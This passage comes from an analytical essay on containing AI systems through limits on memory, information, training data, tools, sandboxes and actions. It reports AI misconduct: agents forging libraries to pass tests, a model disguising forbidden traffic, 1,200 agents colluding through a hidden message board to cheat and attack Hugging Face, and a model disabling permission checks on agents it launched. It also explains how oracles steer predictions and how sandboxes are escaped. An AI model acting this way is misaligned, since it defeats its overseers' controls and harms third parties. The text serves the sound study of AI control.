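| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 25,000 | Almost certainly safe |
| Cray-1 (1975) | 8 MiB | 160 million | Probably safe |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 4 GiB | 13.5 billion | Unknown |
| IBM Watson (2011) | 16 TiB | 80 trillion | Probably dangerous |
| Top-ten supercomputer (2023) | 1,000 TiB | 60 quadrillion | Almost certainly dangerous |

The top and bottom rows differ in speed by a factor of 2.4 trillion, and nobody knows where in that range the true minimum lies. The main reason for calling the Cray-1 safe is that programmers have had that much computing power for decades without producing a general AI, but such a program could exist without anyone having found it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has guessed that human-level AI could run on a home computer from 1995, or on a 286 processor from the 1980s if a superintelligence wrote the software.

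Whether a small machine is sufficient seems hard to settle. Writing a program that works on it shows that it is, but showing that it isn't means ruling out every possible program. Finite memory makes such proofs possible in principle, unlike for the idealized computers of theory, which have unlimited memory. Yet even 64 KiB can be in 2^524,288 different states, far too many to check one by one.

A limit low enough to be safe would be drastic. Desktop computers matched the Cray-1 in the late 1990s, so a cap at that level would rule out practically every computer and phone in use. The author would add a safety factor of at least a thousand to allow for networked machines. Memory limits are far more useful against a known model. Llama 3.1 70B needs 140 GB for its weights, or about 35 GB if they are compressed to half a byte per weight, and a machine with less memory has to keep some of them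 elsewhere.

### Limiting the bits a system receives

Input boxing, a different proposal, would restrict what the AI can find out rather than its hardware. An AI's information at any moment is what it started with, plus what it has received, minus what it has used. Achieving a given result in the outside world takes a certain number of bits of information about that world. If the AI always has fewer bits than the easiest escape requires, it can't escape, however intelligent it is.

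The mathematics comes from control theory. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy, the number of bits it takes on average to specify the system's state. A fair coin under a cup has an entropy of one bit. A controller tries to reduce the entropy by forcing the system into fewer states. Their theorem is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

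where ΔH(closed) is the reduction achieved by a controller that observes the system, ΔH(open) is the most that a blind controller can achieve, and I is the number of bits the observation provides.

In the simplest example, a controller can either leave a fairly tossed coin as it is or turn it over. If it doesn't look at the coin, heads and tails remain equally likely either way. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and can make sure that the coin shows heads. The theorem allows exactly this one-bit improvement.

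The theorem limits only what observation adds to control, and powerful actions may need little observation. In the coin example, a controller that could replace the coin with one already heads up wouldn't need to look at it. Some catastrophes also don't require control in this sense. Steering a city's power grid into one chosen state takes a lot of information, but wrecking it can take less because any of a vast number of broken states would do.

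Critics of input boxing object that a short password can unlock a great deal. Suppose a panel controls 1,000 switches in random positions and opens with a 10-bit code. An agent that learns the code can turn every switch off, which removes 1,000 bits of uncertainty after observing only 10. The theorem allows this. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a fuller account of the same result, defines ΔH(open) as the most uncertainty that a controller observing nothing could remove from any starting distribution. That includes distributions in which the code is known in advance, where such a controller could also remove 1,000 bits. The bound is therefore 1,010 bits, which is more than the agent removes.

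Defenders of input boxing reply that a password is valuable only because it leads to more information, which the box would also withhold. This reply works for the case of a locked message but not for the case of the switches, since turning them all off requires no further information.

A more basic problem is that existing models already contain a lot of information. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B occupy 1.1 trillion bits. Even if only 1 percent of that were knowledge of the world, the model would start with 11 billion bits about people, software and laboratories. Restricting its input afterward could withhold particular facts, such as which computer it is running on, but would not remove knowledge already in the weights, such as how computers work.

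Useful work also needs more bits than some dangerous acts do. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so a scientific paper of 50,000 characters provides about 50,000 bits. A random eight-character password contains about 52 bits. A cap high enough for a model to read one paper would also let through nearly a thousand passwords, so someone would still have to decide which information to allow. The cap is also hard to enforce, because a camera installed to read instructions might pick up vibrations from nearby voices, which a capable enough system could interpret.

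### Withholding topics from training data

Developers can limit what a model learns by removing a topic from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents from the main stage of training by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list. On questions about biological threats, these models scored no better than chance when they had to judge answers one at a time. They did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

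Removing single words and phrases from training data works better than removing whole documents, because a document on another subject can contain fragments of the unwanted one. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Token filtering left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was 1/30. Both methods had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging for their use on models much larger than those tested.

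Keeping the filtered knowledge out is difficult. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing material, the filtering held for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. But that material amounted to only 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering they studied would cost less than $100 for someone who has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model.

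Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. On other proteins, the filtered models improved with size almost as much as unfiltered ones, but they made only about 36 percent of the usual gain in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Most of this loss was in predictions for one family, the retroviruses, and the effect for other families was small or uncertain. Retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its ability to predict viral sequences. This took $47 to $79 of computing time, less than half a percent of the compute used to train the model. *DETER* (2026) tests whether developers, instead of excluding data on a topic, could use it during pretraining to make a model harder to retrain on that topic.

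Knowledge filtered out of a model's training data can be supplied in its context without retraining. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered questions about biological threats well when the context included a passage containing the answer. Withholding a topic therefore also requires control over what the model reads after training, including what it can look up with tools. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider running the model on its own machines could use this to its advantage by keeping the withheld knowledge in a database available only to trusted users.

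General ability may also make up for missing data. Anthropic tested its Mythos-class models on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialized protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for this task. This suggests that filtering the training data of specialized models is of limited use while a general model can do the same work. The Mythos-class models' own training data presumably included plenty of biology, so the result doesn't show that a language model trained on filtered data could do as well.

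### Wiping memory and capping hardware

Withholding data is the only limit on memory and information that still has some effect once people can download a model. Wiping memory between runs and capping hardware memory both require control of the machine the model runs on.

Wiping is simple, since the operator only has to delete the files from one run and start the next from the same instructions. This prevents the system from accumulating knowledge across runs, but each run still begins with everything in the weights. Like a deadline, wiping also leaves in place whatever the agent has changed outside its own files. In early trials by Mishra and Mishra, some agents issued a refund in the session where they first heard about it, although the customer had told them to wait. This meant the work was already done before the later session, which was supposed to require memory. Mishra and Mishra had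 to change their scoring to exclude such cases.

An operator can close that gap by restoring the whole environment after each run, but this also erases the useful work. Wiping is therefore much better suited to a system that answers questions than to one that maintains software, because its repairs have to last. Wiping also doesn't stop a user from saving the output and pasting it into the next run.

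A hardware cap is harder to evade from within, since a program can't use memory that the machine doesn't have. But a program can often run with less memory by taking more time. A model can discard its cache and recompute the keys and values for each new token, which takes far more computation but gives the same output. If the weights don't fit in memory, the machine can keep them on disk and load one layer at a time. Loading the 140 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 70B from a disk that reads 7 GB a second takes 20 seconds per token, so a thousand-token answer takes more than five hours. That is about a thousand times slower than the 50 tokens a second assumed earlier, but the cap doesn't change what the model can eventually work out.

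## Access to tools

Unlike slowing a model down, removing its tools limits what it can do with an answer. A model that has found a flaw in a bank's software can describe the flaw in text, but it can't exploit the flaw without a tool that sends data to the bank.

### How a tool call works

The operator gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. To use one, the model writes a request in a set format, such as the name of a search tool followed by the words to search for. The scaffold, which is software the operator controls, carries out the request, refuses it, or asks a person first, and then adds the result or the refusal to the context as text. Every effect on the outside world passes through the scaffold, so it is a natural place for a limit.

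Many developers connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers. Stein calls the actions that an agent's tools make possible its action space. An agent's autonomy depends separately on its settings. With the same tools, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can ask for permission along the way or work through many steps from a single prompt. An operator can therefore restrict an agent by removing a tool or by requiring approval for each use.

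### Counting and ranking permissions

We can measure compute in FLOP and time in seconds, but tool access is a set of permissions and has no natural unit. We can say for certain that one agent has more access than another only if its permissions include all of the other's. If one agent can read a company's email and another can edit its calendar, neither clearly has more access.

The number of tools an agent has is the simplest measure of its access, but a misleading one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80 to 100 percent. One powerful tool can also make many others redundant. A command line, for example, already lets an agent read, search and edit files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a test of three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks, in which one scaffold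 offered only a command line and two others added separate tools for those functions. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Even with Inkling, the command line alone came second.

Another option is to rank tools by the damage they could do. Stein sorts them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyze it, and action tools that change something outside the agent. Stein also separates narrow tools, such as one that only sends cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as control of a web browser. To estimate the stakes, Stein uses an American survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Each tool gets the rating of the occupation it supports, so file editing counts as medium-stakes and financial trading as high-stakes.

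That rating describes a tool's ordinary use, but a safety case has to cover the worst use. For example, a programmer's file editor can also change a safety system's settings if they are stored in files. The harm a general tool can do depends on everything it can access, which varies between installations. The labels are also uncertain, since human experts agreed with Stein's automated classifier on whether a tool was narrow or general only 72 percent of the time.

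*Beyond Compute* goes further and combines thirteen factors into a single score. Assessors rate each factor from 0 to 10. "Scaffolding and Tool Use" has a weight of 4 percent, so it can add at most 0.4 points out of 10, however many tools a model has. The weight is a judgment, and probably no fixed weight could capture the difference between describing an attack and carrying one out.

### Converting a tool into training compute

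Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a scale that does have a unit. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark without a tool and p* with it. Let C′ be the training compute a model would need to score p* without the tool. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The estimates came from published experiments, which often allowed only a lower bound. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute. The gain from tools was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took only about 0.1 percent of its original training compute.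 With a 20-fold gain, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would perform on those tasks like one trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

Other gains were similar in size but uneven. Learning to use a web browser gave about a 13-fold gain on one set of questions. Looking up similar passages in a database gave a 43-fold gain on one collection of text and almost none on two others. An agent scaffold called LATS let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at short programming problems, a gain of more than 10-fold, but used about 80 times as much run-time compute.

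These models are long obsolete, but the method's main weakness still matters. If no model can do a task without the tool, C′ doesn't exist. For instance, no amount of training lets a model without tools transfer money. Davidson and colleagues left out many agent scaffolds for this reason, and the actions that worry people most are often impossible without tools. A very high gain can also mean only that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark.

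### The same model with and without tools

Recent comparisons mostly report plain scores. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam. The results for DeepSeek's model are DeepSeek's own figures, as quoted in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, and the rest come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Share of errors that tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
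| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 10% |

Models that scored higher without tools gained less from them, perhaps because they already knew more of what they would have looked up. The comparison is loose, since DeepSeek didn't say which tools it used, and the exam excludes questions that a quick web search can answer. The exam also tests only answers, not actions. Without tools, Fable 5.1 would score four points lower on it, but it would be unable to update customer records at all.

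On software repair, the choice of scaffold similarly made less difference to the newer of two models. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed between 33.6 and 53.6 percent of the faults, depending on the scaffold. The much newer Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 76.8 percent with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6 percent with a far more elaborate one. Training may explain part of this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes that model's steady results across scaffolds to training on many kinds of tools and environments.

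The trend doesn't hold everywhere. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Opus 4.5 did 20.5 percent better with Anthropic's own scaffold than with a generic one, though on only ten scenarios. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark and 0.85 on the hard version of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

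Scaffolds with equal average scores can also solve different tasks, which an attacker could exploit. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 solved 82.1 percent of 39 CORE-Bench tasks with each of two scaffolds. The results differed on 12 tasks, so each scaffold must have solved six that the other did not. A user who tried both would have solved 38 of the 39, or 97 percent. A second attempt with the same scaffold might have produced some of that improvement. Still, a safety test that uses one scaffold will understate what a determined user can get from the model.

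### Tools that supply other resources

Some tools let an AI obtain the resources that other limits are supposed to restrict. The permissions below come from a list that Stein adapted from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards.

| Permission | What it can supply | Limits it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search | Information | Filtered training data, restricted input |
| Memory | Notes that outlast a run | Context caps, deadlines, memory wiping |
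| Running code | Computation, storage, new tools | Token caps, context caps, short tool lists |
| Logging in to services | More accounts | Caps per account |
| A wallet | Rented machines, paid help | Caps on compute and hardware memory |
| Control of a browser or computer | Most things that have a website | Any list of narrower tools |
| Phone calls | People who can act for the agent | Bans on tools those people have |
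| Contact with other agents | More copies, or different models | Caps per run on tokens, time and context |
| Laboratory equipment or robots | Experiments, physical effects | Any limit that assumes the output is only text |

Letting a model run code weakens a token cap because the model can write a program in a few hundred tokens and have an ordinary processor do the work. At 10 billion operations a second, the processor performs 3.6 × 10^13 operations in an hour, none of which count toward the cap. This only helps with work that a program can do, such as searching through combinations. Good tools can also save tokens. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tests, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with the command line alone and 1.3 million with one of the richer scaffolds.

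An agent that can execute code can write more tools for itself, so a short tool list may grow. People already use AI to help write tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026.

A wallet is the most flexible permission. At the earlier price of $2 an hour per chip, an agent with $10,000 could rent a server with eight H100s for about 26 days. By the earlier estimate, a downloadable model with 10^11 parameters could generate nearly nine billion tokens on that server in that time. The original provider's token cap would not apply to these tokens. The agent would still need a way to operate the server, so a wallet is most useful together with a browser or code execution.

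Memory tools are becoming standard. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes in Codex, the company's coding agent, when its context fills up, and can search the earlier text. These abilities make a cap on context less effective.

These conversions differ in how much of the missing resource they replace, as a later section discusses. For premise 3, they mean that an operator can't assess a cap on tokens, time or memory without knowing which tools the agent has.

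### Allow-lists, sandboxes and network separation

An allow-list names the tools, commands or web addresses that an agent may use, and the scaffold blocks everything else. This is safer than a list of forbidden items because nobody has to foresee every dangerous one. A sandbox is an environment, often a simulated computer with its own files, where the agent's code runs without access to the rest of the machine. Network separation removes the sandbox's connection to other computers or restricts it to a few addresses.

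*SWE-Bench Pro V2* shows these measures at work. With an open network, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 of those downloaded the project the task came from, which might contain the published fix. The testers then blocked all connections except the one to the model, which prevented every such download. In one run, a Gemini model disguised a forbidden request as permitted traffic, but the filter blocked it. Some agents that couldn't download a software library forged a substitute. The forgeries passed the tests inside the sandbox but failed when the testers reran the work in a clean environment.

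A permission can allow more than it appears to. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic gave its models a tool for reading web pages. Internal tests showed that if a model could write its own web addresses, it could use external services to run code outside the sandbox. Anthropic now limits the tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results.

A developer can use isolation to argue that a system can't reach the means of doing harm, however capable its model is. Lee and colleagues call this a constraint-based claim, as distinct from a capability-based one. It holds only if the developer has found every channel out of the environment, each barrier withstands this particular model, and no permitted tool can have a forbidden effect. The web-reading tool failed the third condition. The second can stop being met even if the barriers stay the same, because,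 as Lee and colleagues point out, a supplier may update the model without the system owner's control.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from outside systems. The agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face over several days (METR, 2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the evaluation, and that the cheating led to the attack, which 700 of them joined. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

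The incident undermines any safety case that treats separate sandboxes as separate systems, because limits on each agent don't limit a group that can share results. Running more agents also makes a breach more likely. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70 percent, and that agent could then share the method with the others.

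A sandbox test, like a capability test, therefore holds only for agents with the resources that the tested agents had. The network block in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* withstood agents that each had 50 minutes and an ordinary programming task. That is weak evidence that it would stop a thousand agents working together for days. A developer who relies on isolation would need to test it with at least as many agents as in actual use, for at least as long, and repeat the test for each stronger model.

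Axios reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents, and OpenAI has also worked on the models' behavior. In a new test based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This progress comes from what Bostrom calls motivation selection, not from a resource limit. GPT-6 Astra is also better at exploiting software. It scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent. If the model's good behavior ever fails, a sandbox will have to contain a more capable attacker.

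### Why permissions tend to widen

Restrictions on tools hinder useful work, so operators are under steady pressure to relax them. OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks on GPT-6 Astra can slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work. When it released the model, it already planned to introduce less restrictive safeguards in the following weeks.

Stein's data show the same pressure across the market. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads. General-purpose tools drove the increase. They make up only 14 percent of published tools but 45 percent of downloads. Downloads reflect what developers try out more than what companies rely on, but the shift is too large to dismiss. Users also don't always wait for a provider's permission. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic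 and OpenAI built their own into their products.

Approval requirements weaken in a similar way, because a person who has to confirm every step loses much of the benefit of an agent. Claude Code has a mode that skips the permission checks. Anthropic also found very rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 itself got around the checks by launching other agents with their permission checks disabled, apparently to finish the user's task.

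Withholding some permissions barely reduces an AI system's usefulness. An assistant that analyzes laboratory data, for example, seldom needs to make payments or phone calls. Code execution is much harder to give up, because software work accounts for 67 percent of the tools in Stein's collection and 90 percent of server downloads. It is also one of the permissions that most weaken other limits.

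## The number of actions and the choice behind each

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take. An operator can also limit how many actions it takes. This limit is simple to set but hard to interpret, because a single action can be a mouse click or a whole program.

### Step budgets and rate limits

A step budget limits the number of actions per run. The scaffold counts the tool calls and ends the run when the limit is reached. For example, *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) limits each run to 20 rounds, with one tool call per round, mainly to stop a failing model from repeating itself forever.

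A rate limit caps the number of actions per hour or day, whereas a budget caps the total. The difference matters for tasks that take many tries. An agent guessing a random four-digit PIN has a 0.2 percent chance of success with a budget of 20 guesses. With a rate limit of 20 guesses an hour, it can try all 10,000 PINs in three weeks, although someone could notice the attempts in that time.

Researchers often find that performance rises with the number of actions allowed, then levels off. In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research tasks, agents succeed more often with 10 tool calls than with 5, but hardly more often with 15. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions from a large store of linked facts. With a limit of 10 calls per question, the agent ran out on 118 of 258 questions and got 63.6 percent right. With 30 calls,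 it ran out on only 11, and raising the limit to 50 made no measurable improvement.

Agents don't always use all the calls they are allowed. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard web-search questions with limits of 10, 30 and 100 calls per tool. It answered 10.3, 10.5 and 12.6 percent correctly. Even when allowed 100 searches, it averaged about 14 and stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. When the scaffold showed it how many calls remained, it reached 12.8 percent with a limit of only 10 calls per tool. A cap therefore reduces an agent's accuracy less if the agent can see the cap and plan around it.

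Extra steps can even lower a model's score. In one *UltraHorizon* (2025) environment, GLM-4.5's score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. These plateaus come from fairly short tasks and mostly from older models, so we can't use them to estimate how many actions a week-long project needs.

The same budget also affects different models very differently. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) counted the steps that agents took on programming tasks in unfamiliar code:

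| Model | Score | Median steps | Middle half of runs | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 160 | 128–205 | 80 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 33 | 26–44 | 36 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 166 | 127–217 | 40 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 73 | 55–93 | 69 minutes |

A 50-step limit would cut short at least three quarters of Opus 5.5's runs but at most a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's, even though the two models score about the same. Opus 5.5 might manage with fewer steps if it had to. Either way, a regulator who set one limit for all models would mostly be restricting how they work rather than what they can do.

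*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) provides some evidence that a cap on actions further limits a model whose tokens are already capped. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks, using the same token budget in different ways. When the model wrote many solutions and the true tests picked the best, it passed 86.7 percent, the equivalent of 13 tasks. When it could run its code, see what failed and revise, it passed all 15. A test result gives the model new information that it can't get by thinking longer about the same prompt. The difference is only two tasks, and the same tests provided both the feedback and the score, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

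### An action has no fixed size

A step budget usually counts calls, but the amount of work done in one call can vary widely. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for GPT-6 Astra to control simulated robots on 700 tasks. In one setup, the model requested movements and measurements through separate tool calls. In the other, it wrote short programs that could chain several movements, check the results and retry. Both setups used the same basic movements and allowed 40 calls to the model per task, or 100 for the most complex tasks. The model solved 63.1 percent of the tasks with separate calls and 71.7 percent with programs. It solved 96 tasks only with programs, and in 52 of those the other setup had run out of calls. In one recorded case, a single program did the work of four calls. The budget limited calls to the model but not the robot's movements,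 so a model that wrote programs could do more under the same limit.

The number of actions an agent takes depends on what counts as one action. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) measures how efficiently agents operate a computer, and counts the same tasks both in single actions and in groups of actions. One agent's efficiency score is 14.4 percent by the single count and 9.1 percent by the grouped count.

A huge number of actions can also involve very little choice. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solves a puzzle by moving disks between pegs, one disk at a time, in about a million moves. The rules allow at most three moves at any point, and a program of a few lines can produce the whole sequence.

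A common unit for actions is the bit. Choosing one of M options conveys at most log₂ M bits, so an agent that makes 20 choices among 1,000 options conveys at most

20 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 199 bits

An agent that submits one program of 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 200,000, may convey as much as

1,000 × log₂(200,000) ≈ 17,600 bits

A step budget counts the program as one of the 20 choices, but measured in bits, the program allows up to 88 times as much. Real programs are far more predictable than random tokens, so they carry fewer bits than this, but a safety case has to allow for an unusual program.

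Counting bits measures the choice behind an AI's actions better than counting the actions does, but it doesn't measure harm. One bit is enough to open or close a reactor's safety valve, while a program of 17,600 bits may only sort a list of names. Limiting an AI to a few bits does keep the number of possible outputs small enough to check. Ten bits allow 1,024 different outputs, and a team could examine all of them in advance. Twenty choices among 1,000 options allow 10^60 sequences, which is far too many to examine.

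### Oracles that answer from a list

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that acts only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns its highest reward by escaping, and has at least one possible output that would lead people to release it. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle can't give that output because it has to choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

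The oracle picks an entry, its operators act on it, and the reward depends on what happens next. If the list contains |L| stocks and the question is which will do best over the coming week, the reward could be

R = (|L| − rank) / (|L| − 1)

where rank is the chosen stock's place at the end of the week. With 101 stocks, the best earns 1, the 51st earns 0.5 and the worst earns 0. The episode ends there, so later questions have no effect on the reward.

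Armstrong and O'Rourke extend the method to questions whose answers are hard to grade. To find the most promising of many research projects, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then base the oracle's reward on how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgment can be entirely subjective. An answer that picks the best of 1,024 drug candidates would need only ten bits and could be very valuable. But this kind of oracle can only choose from a list, so people have to supply the candidates.

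Even a safe-looking answer can influence the thing it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with freedom over its phrasing may choose words that make its prediction come true. An oracle that can only pick from a fixed list can still affect the outcome through its choice, since naming a stock can push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a toy model in which a company's profit is 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of what the oracle predicted. If the company would otherwise have made 6, a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after people read its forecast would therefore predict 10.5 and raise the profit by 75 percent. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same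 whether or not anyone hears it.

Short answers can also combine into a longer message that nobody has checked. For example, operators might trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has only 32 possible answers, all harmless alone, but together they can produce 1,024 unchecked messages. If the operators can grade the answer only after reading both halves, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The operators can prevent this by verifying one oracle's answer, rewarding that oracle and shutting it down before asking the next, but only if they can check each half by itself.

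A similar concern arises when people consult a single oracle often. Twenty yes-or-no answers can lead a reader to any of about a million conclusions, and each answer affects what the reader asks next. An adviser that picks one of 32 options on each of 250 working days conveys up to 1,250 bits in a year. Rewarding each answer separately removes the oracle's incentive to plan how to steer the reader over many answers, much as BoMAI's episodes do. The reader's views could still drift without such a plan, for example if every answer leaned slightly toward what the reader wanted to hear. The bit limit therefore has to cover the whole series of answers.

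### The search behind an action

Two actions can convey the same number of bits even when far more selection went into one than the other. A chess move takes about five bits to state, whether a player picks it at random or after examining a million positions. *Agent Alpha* (2026) describes a computer-use agent that applies this kind of search to ordinary software. The agent runs up to 20 rounds of search and expands five candidate actions at a time. It completed 77.29 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, 4.71 percentage points more than a system that chose the best of ten attempts. The two systems used different models, so search may not explain the whole gap.

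Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n independent outputs, is simple enough to analyze exactly. Besides using more compute, it pushes the result away from what the model would ordinarily produce. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(y) is the ordinary probability of output y and Pₙ(y) is its probability after selection,

D = sum over all y of Pₙ(y) × log(Pₙ(y) / P(y))

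D is zero when selection changes nothing. Researchers had long assumed that D equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is only an upper bound. For n = 100 the bound is 4.605 − 0.990 = 3.615, or 5.2 bits, and for n = 1,000 it is 8.5 bits.

The simplest example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer that scores 1 higher. With n = 10, the selected output is 0 only when all ten samples are 0, which has a probability of 1/1,024. The true divergence is then 0.685, while the formula gives 1.403. As n increases, the formula's value keeps growing, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693, because the model has only two equally likely outputs.

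For a safety case, a cap on n is much more informative than a cap on the divergence, because a dangerous output can become far more likely while the divergence stays small. Suppose an output ordinarily has a one in a billion chance, and further training raises that to one in a hundred while leaving the relative chances of all other outputs unchanged. The output has become ten million times as likely, yet the divergence is only about 0.15, less than the bound of 0.19 for best-of-2. Best-of-2 could at most have doubled the output's chance, because it can only choose an output that is among its two samples.

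*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that when training penalizes divergence, a small divergence doesn't bound the harm if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure when extreme scores aren't too common. But best-of-n may still achieve nothing useful. In simulations for *Catastrophic Goodhart* with n up to 65,536, the true value of the selected output kept rising when the errors followed a normal distribution, but never rose noticeably above zero with the most heavy-tailed errors tested.

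### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a decision rule that limits how strongly an agent selects for high-scoring actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that an agent using this rule, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by how well they are expected to serve the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action.

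*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof of the quantilizer's main property, that its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution if harm can't be negative. The bound holds because the quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.

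Suppose a trader has 1,000 equally likely plans for making money. The plan with the highest score would crash the market and do $1 billion of damage. Picking a plan at random has an expected cost of $1 million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so the expected cost rises tenfold to $10 million. With q = 0.01 it is $100 million, and an agent that always takes the top plan causes the full $1 billion. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plan is harmful. Taylor also proved that, without knowing more about the costs, no other rule does better under the same bound.

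Best-of-n behaves roughly like a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and so does a low-bandwidth oracle that picks from a list of n plans sampled from a trusted source. If the oracle uses ten bits to pick from 1,024 such plans, it can make a harmful plan at most 1,024 times as likely as it would be from the source alone.

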